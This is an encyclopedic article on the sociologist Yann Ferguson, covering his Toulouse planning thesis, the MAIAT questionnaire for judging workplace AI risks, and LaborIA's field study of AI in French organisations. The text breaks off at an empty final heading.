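# Yann Ferguson: career and research on artificial intelligence at work

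## From a Toulouse doctorate to Inria

Yann Ferguson is a French sociologist who studies how artificial intelligence changes work, including workers' skills, autonomy and responsibility. He is scientific director of LaborIA, a research programme on AI and work that France's Ministry of Labour created with Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology. He began as a sociologist of public policy and urban planning in Toulouse, then taught and did research at an engineering school in the same city, where he was publishing on AI by 2019. He joined Inria in 2023 or 2024.

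### The doctoral thesis

Ferguson defended his thesis, *Politiser l'action publique* ("Politicising public action"), on 11 July 2014 at the University of Toulouse II. Daniel Filâtre and Nicolas Golovtchenko supervised it. He wrote it at CERTOP, a sociology laboratory on work, organisation and power that the university runs with the CNRS, France's national research centre. The thesis is about urban planning and does not discuss AI.

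The case begins on 23 June 2000, when Airbus chose Toulouse over Hamburg as the assembly site for its A380 airliner. The public authorities laid out AéroConstellation, a 260-hectare industrial zone north-west of the city, in under three years. The neighbouring towns of Blagnac, Beauzelle and Cornebarrieu planned two new districts for people moving there for the jobs: Andromède, of 210 hectares, and Monges-Croix du Sud, of 57. The industrial zone and the two districts made up the Constellation programme. Its backers wanted to build differently from the rest of Toulouse. Le Mirail, a large modernist district of the 1960s and 1970s, had quickly become the city's problem suburb, and according to Ferguson, the memory of it put local politicians off ambitious planning. Private developers built detached housing estates, gated residences and small flats that sold easily instead.

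Ferguson studied the programme through its "instruments", by which he meant all the methods and means that people deployed specifically to reach the goals of their urban projects. His sixteen varied instruments include a charter of values, an architecture competition, the ISO 14001 environmental standard, a "village" where the construction teams worked side by side, and the intermunicipal authority of Greater Toulouse. Ferguson admitted that "institution" would be a more natural word for the authority, but argued that it was an instrument because it owed its existence to the needs of the programme.

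Most of the evidence comes from 66 interviews that Ferguson held between 2004 and 2011. He spoke to 18 local-government officers, 13 architects and planners, 13 experts, 12 elected politicians, 6 industrialists and 4 property developers. He asked how they had come to take part in an instrument, how it worked, how the people involved dealt with one another and what they thought of it. Some of the industrialists took years to grant him a meeting because they were still busy with the A380. He also used planning documents, press cuttings from 1999 to 2009, and notes from inaugurations and site visits. Before each interview he learned how the instrument was officially supposed to work, so that he could compare this with what he heard. His interviewees each claimed to have had the good idea first. Ferguson often gave up trying to establish who was right and treated the rival claims as evidence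 about the balance of power between them.

The research was part of POPSU, a national programme in which academics in seven French cities worked with the practitioners whose projects they were observing. This gave Ferguson access to seminars, building sites and meals with the people in charge. It was also awkward, because he was studying his own partners and analysing their decisions as "strategies". He noted that the topic of instruments helped to avoid conflict because it sounded technical and apolitical, although he found that instruments did have a political side.

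He set the case against a broader history, in which the "project" replaced the "plan" as the usual tool of French planning. To introduce the contrast, he imagined three people choosing a restaurant. They can assume that one correct answer exists and reason their way to it, or they can argue, vote or agree on a rule. The plan assumes a correct answer exists. During France's decades of post-war growth, the central state's experts forecast the future, fixed targets in advance and then measured how far the results fell short. The project starts from uncertainty, so local politicians, state officials, experts and sometimes residents work out the goals together as they go along, and rely on a good procedure to make up for the lack of certainty. Ferguson borrowed two terms from the economist Herbert Simon to describe the difference. A plan aims at substantive rationality, fitting means to a known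 end, while a project aims at procedural rationality, a sound way of deciding when nobody can specify the end beforehand. He also saw a continuity between them, because planners and project leaders alike claimed to stand above party quarrels while carrying out somebody's political will.

Ferguson found that the instruments used on the Constellation sites did more to organise the people than to settle what they should build. For the two housing districts, the local authorities paid competing teams to study the site, then picked the scheme that left the most room for later changes. In a heading in his thesis, Ferguson calls this the victory of "the one who said the least". The head of the team designing the A380 assembly hall took six months to think the problems through before committing to solutions. Ferguson argues that people can live with technical uncertainty as long as they feel sure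 of one another. The instruments helped by filtering who took part and then giving participants common habits and a common language. Feasts, gifts and shared symbols mattered too.

This brought him to the question in his title. Francis Bacon, Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte had all hoped that science and technique would take government out of the hands of politicians. Lester Salamon, an American scholar of public administration, made a related case for modern policy tools, through which government shares power with outside partners. Critics of "governance" saw a similar loss of politics and regretted it. Ferguson concluded that the instruments in the Constellation programme had politicised public action.

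The planners and architects Ferguson interviewed blamed the poor quality of earlier building in Toulouse on municipal departments that reduced planning to compliance with the rules, and on haggling with developers over land prices. Either way, no elected politician answered for the result. The new instruments made the mayors visible again. Mayors chose the procedures, backed architects against developers, and defended density and social mix against local pressure. In the housing districts, an architecture competition for each block set conditions that developers had to meet before they could build. Ferguson draws on the sociologist Erhard Friedberg's distinction between economic exchange, in which people trade within the existing rules, and political exchange, in which they also try to change the rules in their own favour. A mayor who used a competition to change how developers got access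 to land was therefore engaged in politics, even if party labels counted for little.

The political scientists and planners Philippe Genestier, Bernard Jouve and Paul Boino doubted that local authorities could practise anything like Keynesian economics. They argued that towns have no control over money and do not correct market failures. Towns instead sharpen their comparative advantages to attract investment, which is closer to David Ricardo's economics. Ferguson accepted this argument for the A380 bid, in which the towns of the Toulouse area had united to please a manufacturer. He rejected it for the housing districts, where politicians were deliberately slowing developers down and making them build better than the market required.

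The process became more political without becoming more democratic. Participants needed education and connections, an unstated requirement that excluded residents, minor councillors and junior technical staff. In the committee that followed the industrial project, politicians from opposing parties worked together, away from their public rivalry. Ferguson calls this "institutional evasion" and treats it as more than a minor side effect. Elected leaders gained some of their new freedom of action by keeping voters' particular demands at a distance.

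This conclusion therefore depends heavily on the definition of politics. Ferguson takes it to be the capacity to set collective goals, mobilise resources and make the decisions that achieve them. Someone who sees politics as open disagreement among citizens could call the same closed committees depoliticised. The interviews also favour his reading, since he heard at length from the people who chose the instruments and from only four of the developers whom those people wanted to discipline. He thought the conclusion was unlikely to hold for all urban projects, or for fields such as health and education, because everybody wanted the assembly hall and Toulouse had its own history of weak planning. He did think others could reuse the method of following a policy through its instruments.

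### ICAM and the first work on AI

Ferguson already had a job at the Institut Catholique d'Arts et Métiers (ICAM), a French engineering school with a site in Toulouse, when he defended his thesis. In his acknowledgements, he thanks the school for recruiting him before he had finished. He taught and did research in its human-education department, and stayed attached to CERTOP as an associate researcher.

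By 2019 his research had moved from airport suburbs to the inside of firms. *What artificial intelligence does to people at work*, his chapter in a collection edited that year by the sociologist François Dubet, is a "sociological visit" to a company and is about how employees' behaviour changes when AI is introduced. The Fondation pour les Sciences Sociales, a French foundation that supports social research, had given him an award in 2018. In 2020 he published a critique of the "enhanced organization", about computing power as a possible force of control. His author page on Cairn.info, a French journals platform, lists the article among his most viewed. His work at ICAM also led to MAIAT, a 24-question tool for spotting social risks before an employer introduces an AI system.

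He has also served as an expert for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body with a working group on the future of work.

### LaborIA and the move to Inria

On 19 November 2021 Élisabeth Borne, then labour minister, signed the agreement with Inria that created LaborIA (Ministère du Travail, 2021). Inria dates from 1967. Its job is to research computing and communication technology and help put the results to use, as Ferguson explains in *L'évolution des métiers*, a text for an online course on AI. A sociologist of work is therefore a somewhat unusual member of its staff.

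Ferguson had a role at LaborIA before he joined Inria. In 2022 he signed his work with both Icam and LaborIA as affiliations. On 13 April 2023, Icam still introduced him as its teacher-researcher in Toulouse, in a notice about his appearance the day before on the France Inter radio programme *Le téléphone sonne* (Icam, 2023). The 2024 report on LaborIA's field study, Borel's *Etude des impacts de l'IA sur le travail*, credits the scientific direction partly to Ferguson, now listed as "scientific director of LaborIA, Inria".

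A hearing at Paris city hall on 11 June 2024 helps to narrow the date of Ferguson's move to Inria. He told the councillors' staff that LaborIA had published its second study a few weeks earlier, and his description of it fits the field study. He therefore moved between mid-April 2023 and the spring of 2024, unless he held both posts for a time. The minutes, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et le travail social* (2024), give his title as director of Inria's LaborIA laboratory, without the word "scientific", and he said that he ran it.

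Ferguson told the hearing that his job was to do research for government, which needed findings it could turn into policy, and for the bodies that deal with employment, training and health at work, which needed help understanding a field that had suddenly sped up. He said he received two or three requests a day and gave two or three talks a week. He attributed the surge in demand to ChatGPT, which had turned AI from a specialist matter into a priority for employers. In Ville de Paris, he also mentions advanced discussions with the labour ministry about a study of AI in social work, the subject on which the city had invited him to speak.

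He has stayed with LaborIA since. In March 2025, Café IA (2025) issued a teaching module on AI at work, designed with Ferguson, LaborIA and France Num for employees and trade unions as much as for managers. In February 2026, Arborus (2026) listed him as LaborIA's scientific director in a conference programme. The five-year agreement between the ministry and Inria ran to November 2026.

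## A tool for judging AI before it enters a workplace

Ferguson's "sociological visit" to a company appeared in *Les mutations du travail* (2019), which Dubet edited from a conference at Sciences Po in Paris on 23 November 2018. The conference programme, Fondation pour les sciences sociales' *Les mutations du travail* (2018), lists Ferguson's talk, "When artificial intelligence goes to work: five human stories", in the session on the organisation of work. The chapter probably grew out of that talk. The book's premise was that pessimism about work is understandable but not the best way to analyse how work is changing.

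Ferguson built MAIAT ("measuring the social acceptability of AI at work") at ICAM to help firms anticipate the effects of AI on their staff. He worked with Charly Pecoste, an ergonomist who specialises in how people use computer interfaces. The project ran from March to October 2022, according to Icam's *CONFIANCE.AI*. It was part of Confiance.ai, a French programme that pools research on trustworthy AI from academics and large companies in defence, transport, manufacturing and energy. The immediate case was a voice assistant that lets factory workers enter data by speaking. For their list of risks in *L'IA au travail*, Ferguson and Pecoste drew on a worldwide catalogue of AI uses at work that they coordinated for the GPAI.

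In their slides for *L'IA au travail*, Ferguson, Pecoste and colleagues noted, quoting a 2021 GPAI report, that most trial versions of workplace AI never reach production. They argued that good performance is necessary but not enough, because firms neglect the organisational, practical and social sides. Following the work psychologist Bobillier Chaumon, they distinguished three kinds of acceptability. Social acceptability is a forecast of whether people will use a technology, based on the values and beliefs they already hold. Practical acceptability depends on the experience of using it, such as the time it saves or the workload it adds. Situated acceptability concerns what the technology allows, requires or prevents once it is part of the job.

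### The six criteria

MAIAT has six criteria. Ferguson and Pecoste link three of them (recognition, social relations and surveillance) to workers' well-being, and the other three (autonomy, know-how and responsibility) to their engagement with the job.

Workers can receive recognition for who they are, how they work, the effort they make or the results they get. AI can weaken all four kinds of recognition, for instance by making a worker easier to replace or by hiding what the worker contributed. In one example, only a few technicians could fit a door to an aircraft, and it took them about ten attempts. An AI system halved the number of attempts by calculating points for the technician to follow. The job no longer took any particular expertise, and the technicians refused to use the system.

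For social relations, the authors borrow Yves Clot and Sandrine Caroly's distinction between "collective work", in which people from different trades pursue a common goal, and a "work collective", a group that shares the rules of a trade and argues over what counts as good work. Machines that come between colleagues can damage both. For example, the early designers of automated flight distrusted the voice link between pilots and air traffic controllers and wanted computers to exchange the information instead. Controllers valued the link because they could tell the mood in the cockpit from the pilots' voices.

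Workers' beliefs about surveillance matter as well as the facts. One company let Pepper, a social robot, wander around its break rooms to entertain staff. Employees distrusted the forehead camera it used to interact with people, so the project's leaders stuck a note on it that read "I am not filming you".

Autonomy means that workers can make choices and see their actions as their own. Any automation is likely to reduce autonomy at first, though workers may later gain new room for initiative. The authors warn of "technological paternalism", in which alerts, recommendations and blocks gradually make workers dependent.

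On know-how, the paper draws on a classic distinction in French ergonomics between prescribed work and real work. Prescribed work is the task as the procedure defines it, and real work is what people do to reach the goal when the procedure falls short. On this view, workers show their skill only when following orders is not enough. An AI system can "colonise" real work when it automates what people used to improvise, or when managers insist that everyone follow the algorithm. One supplier to a carmaker was developing such a system for production-line breakdowns, which its most experienced workers had always handled. Sensors would report the fault, and smartwatches and screens would guide whoever was there through the repair.

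The last criterion, responsibility, rests on the principle that nobody can be responsible for an act they were not free to refuse. AI complicates this by splitting a task between worker and machine, and by spreading blame among designers, programmers, sellers and users. A worker may also defer to a system that seems superior. In one case from the dairy industry, a firm could not introduce a collaborative robot to test milk for bacteria because no department would take responsibility for its mistakes in a health crisis.

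### How the scoring works

Each criterion has four yes/no questions. An answer that points to a risk scores 1 and the other answer scores 0, so each criterion gets a mark from 0 to 4. The six marks go on a radar chart. Users then explain each mark in the context of their workplace and write down what they might do about it. Ferguson and Pecoste considered a graded scale but kept the yes/no format because it makes priorities easier to see. They also chose not to have MAIAT recommend solutions, since these should come from the people who do the work.

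The table lists all 24 questions and applies them to voice picking, in which a headset tells warehouse workers what to collect and where. The authors describe this technology but do not score it, so the last column is only an illustration, based partly on their description. The headset recognizes about fifty words, and workers mostly answer "repeat" or "OK". Greeting a colleague triggers an error message. The system also sets the route, which experienced workers used to plan themselves to build a "beautiful pallet" that was balanced and easy to move. The example also assumes that workers log in personally, and that the employer measures their productivity and tells them so.

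| Criterion | Question | Answer that scores 1 | Voice picking (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1.1 Does the system narrow the gap between expert and novice? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 1.2 Does it automate tasks that used to require expertise? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 1.3 Does it remove arduous, thankless, repetitive or dangerous tasks? | No | No: 1 |
| | 1.4 Does it make the result of the worker's activity less visible? | Yes | No: 0 |
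| Social relations | 2.1 Does it introduce communication between machines? | Yes | No: 0 |
| | 2.2 Does it create human-machine interaction at the expense of communication between people? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 2.3 Does it intervene in communication between people? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 2.4 Does it impose standard vocabulary and syntax? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| Surveillance | 3.1 Does it have a camera or microphone that could record workers, or that they might think does? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
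| | 3.2 Does it use identifiers that allow it to collect data on its user? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 3.3 Does anyone use the data to measure the user's productivity? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 3.4 Is the purpose of using the data transparent? | Yes (as printed) | Yes: 1 |
| Autonomy | 4.1 Does it determine the sequence of the worker's actions? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 4.2 Does it send the worker notifications? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
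| | 4.3 Does it reduce initiative or make it harder? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 4.4 Does the worker have agreed leeway in using or interpreting it? | No | No: 1 |
| Know-how | 5.1 Does it reduce direct work? | Yes | No: 0 |
| | 5.2 Does it make the activity easier for anyone to do? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 5.3 Does it make know-how obsolete? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 5.4 Does it generate new tasks for the worker? | Yes | No: 0 |
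| Responsibility | 6.1 Is assigning responsibility for problems a major issue in this activity? | Yes | No: 0 |
| | 6.2 Does it use learning algorithms to adapt to an unpredictable environment? | Yes | No: 0 |
| | 6.3 Does it reduce the worker's room for judgement? | Yes | Yes: 1 |
| | 6.4 Could it lead the worker to step back, through overconfidence, complacency or caution? | Yes | Yes: 1 |

The headset scores 4 for both surveillance and autonomy, 3 for both recognition and social relations, and 2 for both know-how and responsibility. A firm acting on these scores would start with monitoring and the fixed route. It might, for example, go back to letting experienced workers choose the order in which they collect items.

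The scoring of question 3.4 looks like a mistake. As printed, an employer who explains what the data are for scores 4 on surveillance, while one who keeps this secret scores 3. The paper reverses the scoring for other reassuring answers, such as agreed leeway in question 4.4, and it contains similar slips, such as numbering the know-how questions as if they belonged to autonomy. Pecoste (2024) repeated the wording of question 3.4 in *MAIAT* but showed no scores for any question, so the later version does not show which scoring was intended. Anyone using the 2022 paper should probably reverse the scoring for question 3.4.

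There is also a tension within recognition, since the authors argue that AI can weaken recognition of effort by making work easier, yet question 1.3 gives the safer mark to a system that removes arduous tasks. The authors acknowledge that the criteria also overlap. In the warehouse, the single decision to let software plan the route raises the marks for recognition, autonomy, know-how and responsibility. A wide shape on the radar chart may therefore come from one change in the job, so a firm should read the written explanations before concluding that it has four separate problems.

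### Who should use it, and the Watson rulings

Ferguson and Pecoste intended MAIAT first for experts like themselves who advise firms on new technology. They also wanted suppliers of AI systems and their customers to be able to use it unaided. Ideally, a representative group from the occupation concerned would answer the questions together and openly. But they thought so many worrying questions might draw attention away from the system's benefits, so they preferred this open approach where relations at work were already calm.

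A first diagnosis is also weak because people make it after little or no use of the system. They may therefore describe prescribed work rather than real work, especially if only managers take part. Workers themselves can seldom put their real work into words. The authors propose repeating the questionnaire during the trial and after the launch, when people have found new difficulties and sometimes new skills.

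The paper also proposes MAIAT for elected staff representatives on the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the works council that a French employer must inform about organisational changes. A CSE can ask management to recognise an AI system as an "important project", and this recognition leads to an expert assessment of the system's effects on health, safety and working conditions. The authors thought that representatives often knew little about AI and might reject it out of fear or expect too much of it. A common set of questions could help them become better informed and more vigilant.

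They illustrate the need with two French rulings on Watson, IBM's AI software. In 2016 the bank Crédit Mutuel introduced Watson to analyse emails and help answer customers' questions about technical products. The staff health and safety committee, whose role the CSE has since taken over, argued that the software could lead to a new division of tasks within branches. Management denied that the project was important. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such disputes, sided with management and added that Watson would make the employees' tasks easier. But a Paris court ruled that the same use of Watson at another bank, CIC, was an important project because of the number of employees affected, and above all because the limits of a system that learns were still poorly defined.

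In the authors' reading, the Cour de cassation treated the technology as fixed, while the Paris court treated it as something that would keep changing. The rulings show that judges could disagree about whether the same software entitled employees to an expert assessment. It is less clear that MAIAT would have helped. Only question 6.2 deals directly with learning, and answering yes adds one point to one criterion. Repeating the questionnaire would show changes as they happened, but the courts had to decide at the start.

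### Trials and later versions

In 2022, Ferguson and colleagues tried MAIAT on Spix's voice assistant, which workers used to record traceability data. Their other cases included tools for recruitment, diagnosing faulty welds, recognising skin diseases and answering emails. They checked whether people understood the questions and could answer them easily, then interviewed them about the diagnosis. About 30% of the questions needed plainer wording. Users liked the radar chart, and one said they would have made fewer mistakes with MAIAT. The team was also talking to LaborIA, the GPAI, two French occupational health bodies and Renault about using MAIAT. Renault might add it to its standard procedure for new production systems.

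Pecoste and Ferguson presented MAIAT again in the April 2024 issue of the journal *Cadres*. That June, Icam (2024) still described it as under development. By September the research behind it had grown to include four workshops with employee representatives and interviews with users, managers and designers about 17 uses of AI in the Occitanie region. Pecoste had also reworded several questions. Question 6.2 now concerned whether the worker takes part in the system's learning process. A yes to this question sounds reassuring, whereas a yes to the old one signalled a risk, so marks from the two versions may not be comparable.

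Pecoste also reported that MAIAT was not well suited to group use, and that line managers took it up more than the people who worked with the AI systems. This is a serious problem because its designers wanted a representative group to use it. None of the trials compared MAIAT marks with what happened after a system went into service, so there is no evidence yet that a high mark predicts harm or rejection.

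A second tool, DiAG, is closer to the original aim of collective discussion. It draws on MAIAT and on work at LaborIA. Participants spend three to four hours on online activities about their own job and the six criteria, ending with methods for negotiating over AI. Seven people, including some from trade unions and employers' organisations, tested it. They found it useful for discussing work in general, but wanted some parts to be shorter and simpler.

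### Does "acceptability" assume the answer?

The main objection to MAIAT is that measuring acceptability takes adoption for granted. A good deal in the 2022 paper supports this. The paper describes MAIAT as a way of "de-risking" the construction of trust and marking out a path to adoption. The work was part of a programme that aims to put AI into industrial use, and it started from the failure of trials to reach production. None of the 24 questions is about whether the firm needs the system, and no mark, however high, means that the firm should stop.

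Ferguson and Pecoste explicitly refuse to stigmatise workers for "resistance to change". They assume that an AI system always disrupts an occupation, and they look for the social reasons why people accept or reject it. They do not treat the technicians who turned down the aircraft-door system as backward or badly informed. Those technicians stood to lose the skill that set them apart. A manager can use MAIAT to see this before buying the software, and the CSE could use the answers to argue for an expert assessment that management does not want.

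The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell is much more favourable to resistance in *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("Augmented Taylorism", 2025), a general critique of AI at work. Taylorism is a management system that breaks jobs into small, standardised tasks and takes planning away from the people who do them. Carbonell argues that companies use AI to extend this system and so degrade work. Jarrige, reviewing the book in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, reports that it draws on the cases of journalists, cancer doctors and translators. Translators, for example, increasingly correct a machine's errors. Godin (2025), in *L'IA, une machine à dégrader le travail*, reports that Carbonell calls for a social struggle centred on technology. Carbonell invokes the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, in his conclusion, and wants democratic control over production and innovation.

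Carbonell and the designers of MAIAT describe some of the same damage, and both write of "dispossession", but they disagree about how much of it a firm can repair. Ferguson and Pecoste expect that people who have identified a risk together can adjust the system or the job. Carbonell holds that companies use AI primarily to organise and control labour, which would leave little for a questionnaire to fix. In the warehouse, for example, a high mark for autonomy is useful if management will let workers choose their own routes again. But if management bought the headsets to impose fixed routes, the mark only records a conflict that workers will have to pursue by other means. Jarrige regrets that Carbonell did not look more closely at how workers are already resisting, so the book offers limited evidence on how well those other means work.

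MAIAT could meet part of the objection if it began with the question of whether to introduce the system at all, and if "no" was a possible result. It would also matter who answered, because as long as line managers are the main users, workers have good reason to suspect that someone else has already made the decision.

### SOROBOT

Ferguson has also worked on acceptability outside the factory and the office, as scientific co-director of SOROBOT with Jean-Pierre Poulain, who studies the sociology and anthropology of food. This project on the sociology of robotics, planned for 2022 to 2025, covers robots in the food industry, hotels and restaurants. It is part of a programme on "human-centred robotics" in Occitanie. David Rodriguez, a doctoral student at CERTOP and ICAM, carries out the research.

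Rodriguez (2024), in *Acceptabilité des technologies en pratique*, identified 79 restaurants in France that used service robots. Sixty were Asian restaurants, and 62 used robots made by Pudu. Rodriguez planned to collect the restaurants' Google reviews, classify some by hand according to how far customers accepted the robots, and train an AI model to classify the rest. Reviews are free of an interviewer's influence, but they contain little information about the customers, and many are too short or ambiguous to classify with confidence.

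Rodriguez also read the comments under online videos about Pazzi, a French start-up whose robots made pizza without kitchen staff. It opened two restaurants from 2019 and went into liquidation in 2022. Many commenters objected that the robots destroyed jobs and could not match a real pizza maker. To test the second belief, Rodriguez designed an experiment for about 28 people, with sessions due to run from November 2024 to February 2025. Each participant would taste two pizzas and try to tell which a robot had made, first alone and then in a group. In fact, a human pizza maker would have prepared both, so any difference participants tasted would come from their idea of the robot, an effect Rodriguez calls "symbolic contamination" of the food.

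## LaborIA and its study of AI in French organisations

Under LaborIA's founding agreement, the labour ministry would fund the programme and Matrice would run it. Matrice is an institute that trains people, supports new businesses and researches innovation. According to the ministry, LaborIA's mission was to understand how AI affects work, employment, skills and relations between employers and staff, so that companies and the government could change what they do.

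Matrice supplied much of the staff for LaborIA's first large study, LaborIA Explorer, including Jean Condé, a social scientist, and Simon Borel, the sociologist who wrote the final report. Condé and Borel shared the study's scientific direction with Ferguson.

The ministry had planned to survey firms by April 2022 and begin six-month workplace trials that September, but the survey took place in September 2022 and most of the fieldwork in the first half of 2023. LaborIA belongs to a network of laboratories studying AI at work, as Kumar (2026) notes in *AI@Work Labs*. It is unclear whether the ministry and Inria have renewed their agreement since it ended in November 2026.

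LaborIA Explorer combined a telephone survey of decision-makers, repeated interviews with ten people in charge of AI projects, and observation at six workplaces. The researchers started from the six MAIAT criteria, which covered only the risks of AI. They wanted to test these criteria and add the ways AI could help workers.

### The survey of decision-makers

*Usages et impacts de l'IA sur le travail, au prisme des décideurs* (Condé and Ferguson, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 250 decision-makers in companies and public bodies with more than 50 employees. Condé and Ferguson weighted the answers to match French organisations by size and sector. Nearly 40% of respondents worked in human resources, and almost half worked in IT or finance. The interviewers described six kinds of system by what each one does, such as detecting defects or helping with decisions, and avoided asking about "artificial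 intelligence" because people understand the term so differently.

Fifty-three respondents were "users", meaning managers whose organisations had an AI system in use or under way, whether or not they worked with it themselves. Industrial firms were over-represented among the people interviewed, and correcting for this reduced the number of users to 42. Of these, 68% had a system in service, 18% were rolling one out and 14% were still testing one.

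Systems for detecting defects and anomalies were the most common (35%), followed by autonomous machines (19%) and chatbots or automated telephone agents (16%). Only 5% of users had a system for working with language. Users most often said they adopted AI to reduce the risk of errors (81%), improve employees' performance (75%) and cut tedious tasks (74%). In industry, 63% gave health and safety as a reason, compared with 47% of all users. The main obstacles were cost, a lack of in-house expertise and poor compatibility with existing tools. Only 10% mentioned reluctance among staff.

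Of the users, 96% thought AI had had a positive effect, while about half of the non-users expected it to have no effect or a negative one. Condé and Ferguson conclude that much of the fear of AI comes from imagining it, and that people stop thinking of a system as "AI" once it becomes one tool among others.

This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The users were mostly judging projects that their own organisations had chosen, and firms that expect AI to help are more likely to adopt it. Interviewers also asked users about the effect on their own activity or company, but asked non-users about the effect on occupations in their sector.

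The researchers also compared projects at different stages. Among users with a system on trial, 81% reported an effect on the meaning of their work, against 40% of those who were deploying a system or had already deployed one. But 14% of 42 is only about six people. The survey also did not follow the same projects over time, and projects that failed in testing would have dropped out before reaching the later group.

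Some 72% of users reported an effect on autonomy and 29% an effect on relations between people, but an effect on autonomy could mean more of it or less. The survey's list of dimensions also omits surveillance, one of the six MAIAT criteria. Condé and Ferguson call the results exploratory and acknowledge that researchers struggle to reach the people who use AI at work, because managers are cautious about changes they are still negotiating with staff. The other two parts of the study came closer to those workers.

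### The conflict of rationality

The researchers interviewed the ten project leaders three times each over six to nine months. At the six workplaces, they watched people use AI systems that the organisation had already adopted or was still introducing, and interviewed workers, line managers, designers and suppliers. Together, the sites and interviews covered public administration, transport, metalworking, aviation, banking, online retail, consulting and publishing.

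Borel calls the main pattern that the researchers found a "conflict of rationality". Managers usually describe innovation as a sequence of idea, prototype, test and deployment. They judge an AI system by its reliability, safety, cost and productivity, while workers judge it by how it affects their day. Workers want to keep their expertise and their ways of getting round rules that do not fit the situation, and they want recognition for their skill. Borel treats both ways of reasoning as legitimate. They conflict when the cases that the system handles differ from those that workers meet, and nobody finds a compromise.

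The gap often appears after deployment, when managers think the project is finished. At one aviation company, a system that examined engine images for defects flagged many trivial marks and missed some unusual defects that technicians could recognise. The technicians had to check its results and teach it what it had missed, and one of them described the team as the AI's apprentice-masters.

They also wanted to help set the system's sensitivity so that it would work as a safety net, showing which defects both they and the AI had found and which only the AI had noticed. But they did not know how the supplier had set it, or whether it learned from the images they rejected as well as those they approved. They suspected that it did not, because they saw little improvement. Some might not use the AI at all.

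Staff at a public body used a system to look for irregularities in job offers. Its designers said that it saved time and taught new employees the regulations. One employee said that at most one or two offers in ten produced an alert, always about something expected. Another estimated that 90% of the alerts were false, because the software did not account for a particular authorisation required for jobs in one sector. Managers attributed such disagreements partly to a lack of training, since many advisers had started without first learning the job. The report includes no count of correct and false alerts, so both explanations remain possible.

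The staff were also so used to the alerts that the researchers sometimes had to remind them the alerts existed. Borel notes that hiding AI inside familiar software can make people accept it more easily because it does not arouse their fears. But people who do not know they are using AI cannot easily question it.

AI systems also need upkeep. Another public administration had built software to find anomalies in files, based on the regulations in force in 2021. The regulations kept changing, and the software could not learn new rules by itself. Borel compares this to "technological debt", the work an organisation must keep doing on a system to preserve its value. At another public body, a human resources chatbot's answers also became outdated, and the specialists who were supposed to correct them seldom volunteered.

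Borel thinks that lack of recognition mattered more than lack of time, the usual explanation. Maintaining the chatbot was part of the job for the managers assigned to it and fitted their career, but for the specialists it was extra work that did not count in their appraisals. One specialist complained that requests to annotate lists of questions arrived at the last minute, and that nobody asked for the specialists' opinions although they dealt with every employee. Managers had bought AI to remove tedious work, but this also created new tedious work that they had not planned for anyone to do.

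Involving workers early can prevent part of the conflict. One hospital was developing AI to detect problems such as fractures in medical images. Its radiologists said they always spotted fractures, but they did sometimes miss dislocations, so the developers added those. The hospital also dropped a plan to detect multiple sclerosis in brain scans because it seemed expensive and not very useful. However, the tool was also meant for emergency doctors, and it suited them less well than the radiologists who had helped to shape it, because they lacked the radiologists' training and could not tell when it had raised a false alarm.

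Values can also clash. At a digital publisher, the person responsible for search-engine ranking was at first reluctant to use ChatGPT, while management wanted to use it to keep up with competitors. Training or a better interface may not resolve such a disagreement, because the two sides want different things from the work.

### Enabling and alienating AI

A system can perform well and still leave workers worse off. Borel calls one form of this the "performance paradox", in which results improve while human work, or the recognition it receives, suffers. In the "facilitation paradox", AI makes a task easier but removes what made the job distinctive. The technicians who refused the system for fitting aircraft doors had faced both problems.

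Borel distinguishes three outcomes. If there is no compromise, workers fear that AI will replace them, and they resist it or refuse to use it. If a compromise fails, people use the system in "alienating" ways, meaning that their work becomes less their own. If it succeeds, the result is "enabling AI" (*IA capacitante*), which lets workers do and decide more. The French term builds on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people's real ability to act matters, and follows a 2018 report on national AI strategy by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani.

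The table sets Borel's alienating and enabling effects beside the MAIAT criteria.

| MAIAT criterion | Alienating | Enabling |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Existing forms of recognition break down | Workers keep their distinctive expertise, and others recognise it |
| Social relations | Workers fear that their practice will lose its human side | Relations between colleagues become richer |
| Surveillance | Algorithms monitor work and productivity | No direct counterpart |
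| Autonomy | Workers lose independence | Workers gain new abilities and new areas of choice |
| Know-how | Skills and analysis decline | Workers update and broaden their skills |
| Responsibility | It becomes unclear who is responsible | Workers feel more responsible |

Surveillance is the only criterion without a corresponding benefit. Dividing the work differently between people and machines would hardly make monitoring enabling for workers, so a firm's practical choice is probably whether to collect the data at all.

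Borel associates alienating uses of AI with both too much confidence in it and too much caution. Someone who approves everything a system finds has stopped using their own judgement, while someone who ignores it gets no help from it. AI also affects people other than its users. Middle managers may feel downgraded, for example, and AI can either spread power within an organisation or strengthen control from above.

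The outcomes therefore depend less on the software than on how organisations manage its use. Borel recommends designing a system around the people who will use it and consulting them before it is built. Workers also need training to interpret its results. Employers should treat checking and updating AI as real work, with time, qualifications and rewards attached. They should also decide which tasks the system may handle and how much responsibility people keep. A regional transport company was doing this with software that detected malicious programs. It planned to let the software act alone on standard machines when an attack was certain, and to leave doubtful alerts and sensitive machines to its administrators.

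Some of this advice is hard to follow. Organisations often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached its result. Attempts at transparency can also make people less willing to express doubt or share informal knowledge. Participation has limits too, since workers can seldom put everything they know into words.

The site visits show how these conflicts develop much better than the survey does, but they cannot show how common the conflicts are. The researchers looked at a few organisations with very different systems, so the study cannot be used to estimate what share of French workers has enabling AI. They also did not compare similar workplaces with and without AI. Borel acknowledges that it is difficult to separate a system's own effects from those of economic and organisational conditions that existed before it arrived.

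The study also covered only the beginning of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The survey took place two months before the launch of ChatGPT, and Condé and Ferguson noted within months that the survey already needed a new category. The later fieldwork included generative AI at the publisher, but most of the systems Borel describes found, sorted or predicted things and left the rest of the task to a person. The idea of a conflict between managers' and workers' reasons could apply just as well to a system that writes the whole document, but the particular compromises in the study might not, since many depend on the worker still doing most of the job.

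### Does AI transform more jobs than it removes?

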